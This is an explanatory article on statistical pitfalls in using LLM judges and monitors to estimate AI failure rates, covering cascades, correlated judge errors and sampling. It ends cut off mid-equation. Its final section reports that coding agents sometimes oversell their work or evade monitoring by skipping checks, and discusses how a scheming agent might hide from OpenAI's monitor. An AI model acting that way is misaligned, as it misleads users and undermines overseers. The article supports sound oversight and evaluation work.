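The full system escalates uncertain comparisons to stronger models first. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges every comparison. If its confidence is too low, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict. A team that needs a verdict on every item would have to send those comparisons to people.

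Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the items that the earlier judges escalated. Each of the three calibrations may fail with probability $\delta/3$, so the chance that any fails is at most $\delta$. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1 and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Items decided automatically | Share of decided items that reached GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
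|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 17.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 90.2% |

These targets are higher than GPT-4's rate of agreement with people when it judges everything, which was about 78% on ChatArena. With one simulated annotator and an 80% target, the cascade decided 77.6% of the comparisons at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. The results in the table used more simulated annotators (five on TL;DR and ChatArena, three on Auto-J), which is much more expensive. On ChatArena, using five annotators raised the share decided only from 60.9% to 63.2%, and cost 2.8 times as much per comparison as a single GPT-4 call.

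The guarantee assumes that the calibration set comes from the same population as the items the system will judge. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others. More than 90% of runs still met the target, but the share of items the system decided automatically fell from 48.1% to 31.8% when the target was 90%.

### What agreement leaves open about the failure rate

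Now suppose that the judge marks single outputs as failures or passes. The team keeps the confident verdicts, and reviewers correctly label everything else. Let $a$ be the share of the pool whose verdicts the team keeps. Among those kept outputs, let $f$ be the share that are false alarms and $m$ the share that are missed failures. The estimated failure rate is then off by

$$\text{bias} = a\,(f - m).$$

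The guarantee limits $f + m$, but the bias depends on the difference between $f$ and $m$. If the team accepts 80% of the verdicts and 90% of those are right, the estimate can be off by up to 8 percentage points, which is more than many failure rates.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 outputs contains 500 failures, a rate of 5%, and the team keeps 8,000 verdicts. All three judges in this table meet a 90% agreement target.

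| False alarms among kept verdicts | Failures missed among kept verdicts | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 13% |
| 400 | 400 | 5% |
| 0 | 500 | 0% |

In the second row the estimate is exactly right, but the team misses 80% of the failures, so an accurate estimate of the failure rate doesn't show that the system finds failures. In the third row the judge passes every failure with high confidence, yet still agrees with reviewers on 93.75% of the kept outputs.

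When failures are rare, a judge can meet a high agreement target without detecting any failures. In this pool, a judge that confidently passed everything would agree with reviewers 95% of the time, so the calibration would usually let the team keep all its verdicts. The judge in the running example instead flags too many outputs as failures. It is right on 93.4% of outputs, so a 90% target would usually let the team accept every verdict and report a failure rate of 8% instead of 5.04%.

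This problem is less visible when the judge compares two responses, because its errors mostly cancel in the win rate if it wrongly prefers each system about equally often. False alarms and misses can't be expected to cancel in a failure rate, because nothing makes them equally common.

A stricter target reduces the possible bias but leaves more outputs for people to review. The next table uses the agreement rates and kept shares that *Trust or Escalate* reports for ChatArena, and shows the largest possible bias if the same figures applied to failure verdicts.

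| Target agreement | Average agreement reached | Verdicts kept | Left for people | Largest possible bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 24.8 |
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 14.5 |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 8.7 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% | 51.9% | 4.4 |

Even in the last row, people would label more than half of the pool, and the estimate could still be off by 4.4 points. To keep the possible bias below half a point while accepting 80% of the verdicts, the team would need about 99.4% agreement. Certifying that level at $\delta = 0.1$ takes at least 368 calibration items above the threshold with no disagreements. Reviewers disagree with one another so often that this is unrealistic on most tasks.

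Reviewing a random sample of the accepted verdicts, drawn with known probabilities, takes much less work. If 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, 400 reviews estimate the bias with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the team can then subtract the estimated bias. The team can also estimate the bias from the calibration labels if they come from the same pool. A fresh sample is safer, though, because the team chose the threshold for the judge's good performance on the calibration labels, so those labels will make the judge look slightly too accurate.

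### Tests with newer judges

The thresholds work best when higher confidence goes with higher agreement, but it doesn't always. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes fell as its confidence, estimated using simulated annotators, rose. They then repeated the experiment with two cascades of newer open models, four datasets and an 85% target. At least 90% of runs should have met the target, but the share that did ranged from 37.0% to 90.8%. The lowest shares, 46.9% and 37.0%, were on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons about helpful and harmless behavior.

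Confidence scores that rank verdicts poorly shouldn't by themselves break the guarantee. If the team fixes its list of thresholds beforehand and stops at the first one that fails, a poor ranking makes it stop early and accept fewer verdicts, but the error bound still holds. Success rates below 50% therefore suggest that something else in the test also departed from the theorem's conditions. Whatever the cause, a team should check the agreement rate on fresh labels from its own data before relying on it.

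Jin and colleagues replaced the simple average with a small neural network. They run the judge with every subset of each annotator's examples and train the network to give higher scores to verdicts that match the human label. The network raised the success rate in all eight tests, but only to 51.6% and 42.8% on HH-RLHF. The method also needs a lot of compute and data. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 subsets, so each comparison takes 155 judge calls, and training used about 3,000 more examples per dataset.

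In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compute a confidence score from only two calls to the judge. Judges often favor whichever response comes first, so the method runs the judge on both orders and averages its probabilities that response A is better. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average, calculated like semantic entropy but over the two possible verdicts.

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A is shown first and 0.45 when it is shown second, the average is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69. The first probability alone would have given an entropy of 0.20. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on MT-Bench, this score gave a correct verdict higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators.

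SCOPE also uses a looser rule for the threshold. It accepts the largest set of calibration verdicts in which the number of errors is at most $\alpha$ times the number accepted, minus one. With 200 accepted verdicts and a 10% limit, it allows 19 errors, while the rule of Jung and colleagues allows 14. SCOPE's guarantee is weaker because it keeps the error rate below the limit only on average over calibration sets, while the rule of Jung and colleagues does so in at least 90% of individual runs. In the experiments, SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs probably exceeded 10%.

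At this limit, SCOPE accepted from 24.6% of verdicts for the weakest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a stronger one on RewardBench. In the second case, nearly all the judge's errors would enter an estimate without human review, and the estimate could be off by as much as 9.6 points. When the limit was halved to 5%, SCOPE accepted only 7.2% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 1.8% of the weakest judge's. The method also needs access to the judge's probabilities, and it works only for comparisons because it shows the judge the two outputs in both orders.

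### Learning when to escalate in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied escalation to human moderators. Their judge model checks whether a post breaks a given rule. It can answer "yes" or "no", or mark the case as inconclusive, either because the evidence is insufficient or because the policy doesn't cover it. A regression model then uses inputs such as the probabilities behind the answer, the judge's stated confidence and the inconclusive flags to predict whether the judge is right. Bachar and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it made the judge more confident without making that confidence more accurate.

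The escalation threshold depends on cost, with a human review costing about 64% as much as an undetected error. On OpenAI's moderation dataset with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best simple rule, based on the gap between the two most likely answers, escalated 331 of about 900 items at a reported cost of $132. The learned rule escalated 148, or 16%, at a cost of $38.

Most of that saving came from avoiding unnecessary reviews. The reported accuracy scores imply that the learned rule caught 105 of the judge's 150 errors, while the simple rule caught 117. About 6% of the verdicts it accepted were wrong.

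The dollar figures also overstate the benefit. The cost formula charges for every error that the system trusts and subtracts the same amount for every error it catches, so it counts each caught error twice. Counting each error once, the learned rule costs as much as about 140 undetected errors, compared with 245 for the simple rule and 150 for accepting every verdict. The learned rule is still much better than the simple one, but at these prices it is only slightly better than no human review at all. (A threshold chosen for the corrected cost might do better.)

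On a harder set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages, the learned rule lowered the cost for several judges but did no better than the best simple rule for the Qwen and Llama models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered the reported cost from $51 to $40 by escalating 20 videos instead of 90. The accuracy scores imply that those 20 contained only 8 of the judge's 45 errors, so a rule can reduce the reported cost by escalating less while still missing most errors.

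A fixed penalty for every error also treats severe and trivial failures alike. If preventing one failure of a certain kind is worth a thousand reviews, it is worth escalating any output with more than a one in a thousand chance of being such a failure. A team would have to set that threshold separately, and a judge's probabilities are rarely reliable at such low values. The test sets also contained a fixed number of judge errors, so the error rates don't show how often the system would fail on ordinary traffic.

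*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system that passes each text through up to three model reviewers before it reaches a clinician. Each reviewer labels the text repeatedly until one label has a clear lead, and escalates the text if none does. On 161 responses related to suicide and self-harm, the share of safe responses wrongly flagged fell from 15.9% with a single model call to 9.5%, while the share of unsafe responses missed stayed about the same. Both rates exclude the escalated texts.

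The method's formal guarantee applies to the label the model would give most often, which may be wrong. If a model labels a dangerous message safe 99 times in 100, repeating the question will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A judge can be uncertain for two different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's own ignorance, which more human labels can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is real disagreement among experts. Labels can measure it more accurately but can't make it go away. (Bachar and colleagues use the same words differently, for missing evidence and gaps in policy.)

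Confidence thresholds tend to escalate items that are hard for people as well as items that are hard only for the model. Jung and colleagues collected several new human labels per item on ChatArena. On average, 81.5% of people gave the majority answer on items where the cascade had abstained, compared with 90.2% on items it had decided. Some of the escalated items were therefore hard for people too, and a single extra label would not settle them.

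Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate the two. The judge predicts how a group of experts would divide between the possible verdicts. A regression on existing labels estimates how far to trust that prediction and expresses the trust as a number of labels, $\lambda$. If the judge predicts shares $\hat q$ and $n$ real labels give counts $c$, the combined estimate is

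$$m = \frac{\lambda\hat q + c}{\lambda + n}.$$

The entropy of this estimate, $H(m)$, is the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)\mid c]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\,p\mid c)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $p$ is the true division among the experts, and $I(y;\,p\mid c)$ is how much we would expect to learn about $p$ from one more label $y$.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two outputs, and its prediction counts as much as five labels. Experts have labeled the first output 40 times, with 20 votes on each side, and nobody has labeled the second. Both have the maximum entropy, so an entropy-based rule treats them the same. But in Lail's model, a label on the second output would reduce the expected squared error about 59 times as much as another label on the first.

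Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would come out. Its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was a poor predictor of its accuracy. Confidence averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it contained only a hint that the die was weighted, though the predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. With detailed descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged 14.8. Across all the dice, higher confidence was weakly correlated with larger errors (rank correlation 0.22).

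The high confidence in the first case may reflect confidence that an even split is the best guess when the model has no information. Even so, the number would be no more useful for deciding what to escalate.

The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and almost none with the true randomness of the dice. But the test favored this estimate, because the regression was given information about how informative each description was. Plain entropy's correlation with the judge's true error was nearly as high, at 0.57.

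The second test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail revealed up to ten labels for each pair, let each rule choose a tenth of the pairs for more labels, and measured how much closer the estimates came to the true division of opinion.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
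|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Stated confidence | 8.1 |

Entropy and stated confidence did no better than random choice. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, but escalating the pairs with the fewest labels first worked about as well and needs no model. The regression treated the judge as almost equally reliable on every pair, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison was between entropy and the expected gain from one more label, and its result was inconclusive. The 15.0 figure comes from an exploratory analysis with one judge model.

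When a team estimates a failure rate from new outputs, none of them have labels yet, so label counts can't rank them. If the judge also seems equally trustworthy on all of them, the epistemic ranking nearly matches the entropy ranking. The method would help only if it could identify which outputs are unfamiliar to the judge, which wasn't tested on ChaosNLI.

The right kind of uncertainty also depends on how the team uses the reviews. Suppose a share $p$ of experts would call an output a failure, the judge's score is $s$, and one randomly chosen expert gives the label $y$. The expected squared gap is

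$$\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2] = p(1-p) + (p-s)^2.$$

The first term is expert disagreement and the second is the judge's error. In weighted random review, the best probability of reviewing an output depends on their sum, so contested outputs should be reviewed more often even if the judge has scored them correctly. With a threshold, nobody reviews the accepted outputs, and only $s-p$ affects the estimated average share of experts who see a failure. If experts split evenly on an output and the judge scores it 0.5, the team can accept that score without adding bias. Rounding the score to a pass or a failure would add an error of half an output.

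When the judge confidently passes an output that every expert would call a failure, nothing in its answer marks the output as doubtful. In some of Lail's simulations, the judge's accuracy varied but its confidence did not indicate how accurate it was. The method's advantage over entropy was then only 3.6 percentage points, measured against the best possible choice of items. Adding a moderately good signal of familiarity from outside the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points.

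## Escalating where judges disagree

When one judge is confident but wrong, a second judge may give a different verdict on the same output. A team can therefore run several judges on every output, accept unanimous verdicts, and send the other outputs to human reviewers. The reviewers then correct many mistakes that a single judge would have made. They never see the mistakes that all the judges share, so the error in the estimated failure rate depends on how common those are.

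### What unanimous verdicts hide

Suppose a pool of 10,000 outputs contains 500 failures, and each of two judges misses 100 of them, or 20%. If the judges err independently, both miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%, or 20 failures. If their misses have a correlation of $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

$$0.2^2 + \varphi \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16\,\varphi.$$

The table shows what happens when reviewers label every split correctly and the judges never flag the same good output. The true failure rate is 5%.

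| Correlation between misses | Failures both judges miss | Failures in the splits | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 (4.0%) | 160 | 4.80% |
| 0.39 | 51 (10.2%) | 98 | 4.49% |
| 0.60 | 68 (13.6%) | 64 | 4.32% |
| 0.69 | 75 (15.0%) | 50 | 4.25% |
| 1 | 100 (20.0%) | 0 | 4.00% |

As the judges become more alike, reviewers find fewer failures among the outputs the judges disagree on, and the failure-rate estimate gets worse. Nobody reads the outputs that both judges passed, so a team that finds only 50 failures among the disagreements can't tell whether its judges rarely miss a failure or both miss the same 75.

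Judges can also share false alarms, which raise the failure-rate estimate and can offset some of the effect of shared misses. The same can happen with verdicts that a confidence threshold accepts.

### How similar the judges' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every judge with a more accurate model could therefore make the judges' remaining mistakes more similar.

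The same study used some models to judge the answers of others. A judge usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven companies labeled 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, and a verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among the 100 people who had labeled the pair. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli converts the average $\bar\varphi$ for $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

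$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

With that average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best judge from each company was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

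The nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and split on 681. Their majority verdict was wrong on 280 pairs, and 251 of those were splits, so sending every split to reviewers would have corrected about 90% of the errors while requiring them to read 68% of the pairs. The other 29 errors were unanimous and made up 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so errors and splits are probably both more common than they would be on clearer tasks.

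The direction of the judges' shared errors also matters for estimating failure rates, and *Beyond Consensus* (2025) suggests that many of these errors are missed failures. It tested 14 language models as judges and found that they recognized correct outputs well but had an "agreeableness bias" that made them less reliable at rejecting incorrect ones. A panel of such judges will often agree to pass an incorrect output.

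### When another judge is only a copy

Since a new judge may add little, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use human or other reference labels to decide which judges are worth running. The team first runs every candidate judge on a labeled audit set. It groups the outputs by their pattern of verdicts, such as "pass, pass, flag", and predicts that each new output will fail at the rate of its group. If $R(S)$ is the squared error of these predictions with the panel $S$, the value of adding judge $j$ is

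$$g(j \mid S) = R(S) - R(S \cup \{j\}).$$

A judge is a copy if this gain stays below a threshold, normally 0.005, on held-out labels. It is a complement if the gain exceeds the threshold on the whole audit set, and it then joins the panel. It is a specialist if the gain exceeds the threshold for only one kind of output, and the policy calls it only for that kind.

The threshold can exclude a useful judge when failures are rare. Suppose the failures that the current panel passes make up 0.4% of the pool. A new judge that caught all of them with no false alarms would reduce the squared error by less than 0.004, so the default rule would treat it as a copy unless those failures were concentrated in one declared group. A lower threshold would keep the judge, but the audit set would have to be large enough to contain some of these failures.

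To route cases to specialists, the policy needs a signal that is available before the extra call. Zhu and colleagues use which model wrote the solution for math problems, and the results of public tests for programs. On JailbreakBench, a safety dataset, they use an existing GPT-4 verdict. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows the instructions, they use the dataset's labels, which mark each question as ordinary or as one of several kinds of trick question. Ordinary traffic doesn't come with such labels, so a deployed system would have to predict them.

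The next table shows accuracy at different call budgets, with the average cost in parentheses. A language-model call costs 1 and an automatic check costs 0.1. The three middle columns use thresholds of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001.

| Dataset | Strict threshold | Default | Loose | Every judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (validity of math reasoning) | 63.7% (1.3) | 68.4% (2.9) | 67.9% (3.1) | 66.7% (6.1) |
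| MBPP (programs that may fail hidden tests) | 97.9% (1.0) | 99.0% (1.5) | 99.2% (1.5) | 96.2% (6.1) |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 83.5% (1.0) | 85.3% (2.3) | 86.9% (3.7) | 84.1% (7.0) |
| LLMBar (instruction following) | 74.4% (2.0) | 73.3% (3.5) | 73.0% (4.1) | 66.9% (7.0) |
| MATH-500 (hard math) | 91.7% (1.0) | 92.0% (1.7) | 92.1% (2.7) | 93.1% (5.0) |

On two other datasets, Arena100K (chatbot comparisons) and SummEval (ratings of summaries), the method stopped after one judge. On RewardBench, it used 1.8 calls and was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

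The last column makes large panels look worse than they are. Seven judges with yes-or-no verdicts can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and an audit set of a few hundred labels leaves many of those patterns with few or no examples. When Zhu and colleagues combined all the verdicts with a regression instead, the squared error was lower than with the default policy on all five datasets in the table. The policy's main benefit is therefore fewer calls.

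Copies of a judge do harm when a team just counts votes. Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel. Their policy ignored the copies, but the squared error of a method that weights judges by estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Exact copies are easy to detect, though, and the choice of judges was less stable in ordinary use. On LLMBar and JailbreakBench, halving the audit labels produced a selection of calls that overlapped with the original by only about 25%.

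### Where the doubtful cases go

Zhu and colleagues' system uses no people after the audit. When its judges disagree, the verdict comes from another model or from the prediction for that pattern of verdicts. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) uses short programs instead of language models for the first round of grading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 of these programs, which score responses on qualities such as logical coherence. The system tunes them on 500 labeled comparisons per dataset and keeps fewer than twenty. Each remaining program votes for the response with the higher score, or abstains if the scores are close, and a statistical model combines the votes. If the combined verdict is uncertain, a language model decides.

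The programs alone matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets. Sending doubtful comparisons to OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, raised this to 82.2% and was more than twice as fast as using that model for every comparison. GPT-5 reached 85.7%. For most small models, accuracy peaked when the programs sent them 32–42% of the comparisons. The reference labels for two of the datasets appear to come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

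The combining step uses how often the judges agree to estimate how far to trust each one. Such methods usually assume that judges err independently, given the right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) warns that language-model judges often break this assumption, which can make the combined verdict confidently wrong. In Kohli's main test, a standard method of this kind was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%.

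*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair that sends doubtful cases to people. The system checks whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image under eleven rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can answer directly or reason first. A small model predicts whether each method will be right, and sends the photograph to a person if both seem likely to fail or neither seems likely enough to succeed. This can catch errors shared by both methods, which a rule that escalates only disagreements would miss, provided they resemble errors in the 6,550 labeled training examples.

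The two versions were often wrong on the same images. One was wrong on 32.0% of the 1,405 test images and the other on 30.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 9.8% of the images. Both were wrong on 20.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.51.

Reviewers received 21.7% of the images, and overall accuracy was 82.8%, counting every human label as correct. The routing worked better than reviewing the same number at random, which would have given about 76%. All the remaining errors were among the unreviewed images, about 22% of which had the wrong verdict. Lyu and colleagues note that the reviewed images are not a random sample, so labels from those reviews can't be used to estimate the error rate among the unreviewed images.

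### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued about the same problem in the 1990s. New DNA-based tests for chlamydia seemed to detect infections that the older method, growing the bacteria in a culture, had missed. Many researchers measured the new tests' accuracy with discrepant analysis. They ran both tests on everyone, used a third test only where the first two disagreed, and counted every agreement as correct. Hadgu (1996) pointed out in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that this overstates accuracy even if the third test is perfect.

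An example from the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, shows how large the distortion can be. Of 220 people, 51 have a condition, and a new test detects 44 of them, a recall of 86.3%. The new test and an older one agree on 211 people, but both are wrong on 7 of these, missing 6 cases and calling one healthy person positive. If researchers use a perfect third test only on the 9 disagreements, they will count 46 cases and credit the new test with finding 45. Its recall then appears to be 97.8%, and the estimated share of people with the condition falls from 23.2% to 20.9%.

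*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, which defended the method, reasonably concluded that it biases specificity only slightly, and generally less than relying on culture alone. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, and in the FDA's example it rises only from 99.4% to 100%. But the paper also found that estimates of recall depended critically on how often culture gave false positives. Recall is also easier to distort because its denominator is smaller. Six missed cases are a much larger fraction of 51 patients than of 169 healthy people. Shared misses can distort recall for rare AI failures in the same way.

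The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate recall and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant analysis. It tells researchers to apply the reference test to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also says that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended. Some researchers still retest the disagreements but don't use the results to change the accuracy figures. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test on 86 conflicting results but doesn't reclassify any of them, because the third test could also be wrong.

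### Estimating shared misses from the overlap

Capture-recapture is meant to estimate how many failures all the judges missed, without anyone looking for those failures. Ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If the second catch represents the whole population, this share should match the marked share of the population, as the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* explains.

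Suppose one judge catches 60 failures, another catches 50, and 40 of these are the same. (Reviewers first have to remove the false alarms, which would otherwise distort the counts.) The first judge caught 40 of the second judge's 50 failures, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all failures, there are

$$\hat F = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

failures in total. The judges caught 70 different ones, so they missed only about 5.

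The calculation assumes that one judge is no more likely to catch a failure when the other catches it. If the pool contained 100 failures, independent judges would both catch about 30 of them. An overlap of 40 corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, close to the average that Kohli measured. Judges as correlated as Kohli's could therefore have missed 30 failures, six times the estimate.

The overlap can make the estimate too low even if the judges share no particular weakness, because some failures are harder to see and both judges tend to miss them. Suppose 50 of 100 failures are obvious and each judge catches 90% of them, while the other 50 are subtle and each judge catches 30%. If the judges make independent mistakes within each group, each catches 60 failures on average, 45 of which the other also catches, so the formula gives a total of 80 instead of 100.

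Epidemiologists avoid this assumption by drawing one of the two samples at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the random sample an "anchor stream" in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. They count cancer recurrences in Georgia by checking the medical records of a random sample of patients and combining the results with less reliable signals. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) applies the same design to sources such as voluntary flu testing, which cover an unrepresentative group of people.

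If a random sample of the pool contains 20 failures and the two judges caught 14 of them between them, that suggests they caught 70% of all failures. Since they caught 70 failures in the whole pool, the estimated total is 100. This method works however similar the judges are, but finding 20 failures in a pool with a 1% failure rate takes about 2,000 random reviews.

### Sampling the unanimous verdicts

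A team that already knows the judges' verdicts can use its human labels more efficiently by sampling separately from the outputs the judges disagree on, those they all flag and those they all pass. The usual stratified mean of these three groups is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, however correlated the judges are.

Suppose two judges score the earlier pool of 10,000 outputs, 500 of which are failures. Both judges pass 9,000 outputs, including 75 failures, and both flag 400, of which 375 are failures. They disagree on the other 600, of which 50 are failures. If humans review only those 600 and the judges' shared verdicts are accepted for the rest, the estimated failure rate is 4.5%, compared with a true rate of 5%. The estimate is low because the 25 shared false alarms offset only a third of the 75 shared misses.

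| What people review | Labels | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All splits, with unanimous verdicts accepted | 600 | 4.5% | 0 |
| A random draw from the whole pool | 600 | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| 92 splits, 54 unanimous flags, 454 unanimous passes | 600 | 5.0% | 0.42 |
| All 600 splits, 50 unanimous flags, 400 unanimous passes | 1,050 | 5.0% | 0.42 |

In the third row, Neyman's rule, applied with the true failure rates, puts three-quarters of the labels where the judges agree that nothing is wrong. The resulting standard error is only slightly smaller than the half-point bias in the first row, so the splits-only rule isn't much worse in this pool. But reviewing more splits can't reduce that bias or reveal its size, whereas the stratified sample's error can be measured and shrinks with more labels.

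The last row uses 450 more labels than the third, but its estimate is no more precise. Reviewing every split makes sense if the team wants to correct those verdicts, but it doesn't compensate for too few labels among the unanimous passes.

The sample from that group is also the most likely to contain no failures. If the judges all missed the same 7 or 8 failures, 454 reviews would find none of them about two times in three. The only estimate would then be the rule of three's upper limit of about 60 missed failures.

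## Reviewing only what a monitor flags

Under the simplest escalation rule, people review only the outputs that an automated monitor flags. In the pool of 10,000, this rule gave an estimated failure rate of 3.2% when the true rate was 5.04%. AI companies now use the same rule to supervise coding agents, models that write and run software with little human help. Their pools of outputs can be thousands of times larger, and serious failures are probably much rarer.

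### OpenAI's monitor as a review design

According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the coding agents its employees use. The model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and looks for behavior that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and people see only the sessions it flags.

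Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own aims. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was about one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions, so these alerts sent people about 0.005% of the traffic. The failure rate could be lower than that, because many of the alerts came from tests staged by OpenAI's staff and some of the others may have been false alarms. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out every failure that the monitor missed. Screening more than 99.9% of the traffic doesn't fix this, because a session without a flag still has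 no chance of human review.

A lack of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught such a case. Suppose it catches each case with probability $r$ (its recall), independently of the others. The chance that it misses all $k$ cases is then $(1-r)^k$. With a recall of 90%, it would miss both of two cases only 1% of the time. With a recall of 10%, it would miss all of 28 cases about 5% of the time. A scheming agent might also try to hide what it is doing, so recall could be lowest for the cases this level is meant to catch.

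The coverage figure describes only the traffic that OpenAI chose to monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its monitors did not run on the internal evaluations that led to a serious security incident in July 2026.

### A survey that double-checks only severe verdicts

In a 2026 survey, the AI research organization Transluce examined 8,600 sessions to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real use. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Transluce looked for two behaviors, overselling and evading monitoring. An agent oversells when it gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and it evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission.

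The judge, Claude Opus 5, applied a detailed written rubric for each behavior. It recorded whether the behavior was present, whether that decision was a "tough call" that could have gone either way, and whether the case was severe. Under the rubric, a severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, and the transcript had to contain strong evidence. Transluce reported severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

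The researchers particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. They ran draft rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the ones marked severe, and compared the judge's verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. They then asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make the best case against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. The second model did not challenge verdicts that a session was fine or that a case was not severe.

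A check like this can only lower the count of severe cases. Suppose 200 of the 8,600 sessions contain severe overselling, a rate of 2.3%. The judge marks 210 sessions as severe, but only 150 of them are, so its raw rate is 2.4%. The second model then removes 50 of the 60 false alarms, along with 5 real cases. Precision rises from 71% to 94%, but the estimated rate falls to 1.8%. The raw rate was nearly right because the 60 false alarms roughly offset the 50 missed cases, and the check removed most of the false alarms without finding any of the missed cases.

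If the check were perfect, and removed every false alarm and nothing else, the estimate would be

$$\hat\theta = r\,\theta,$$

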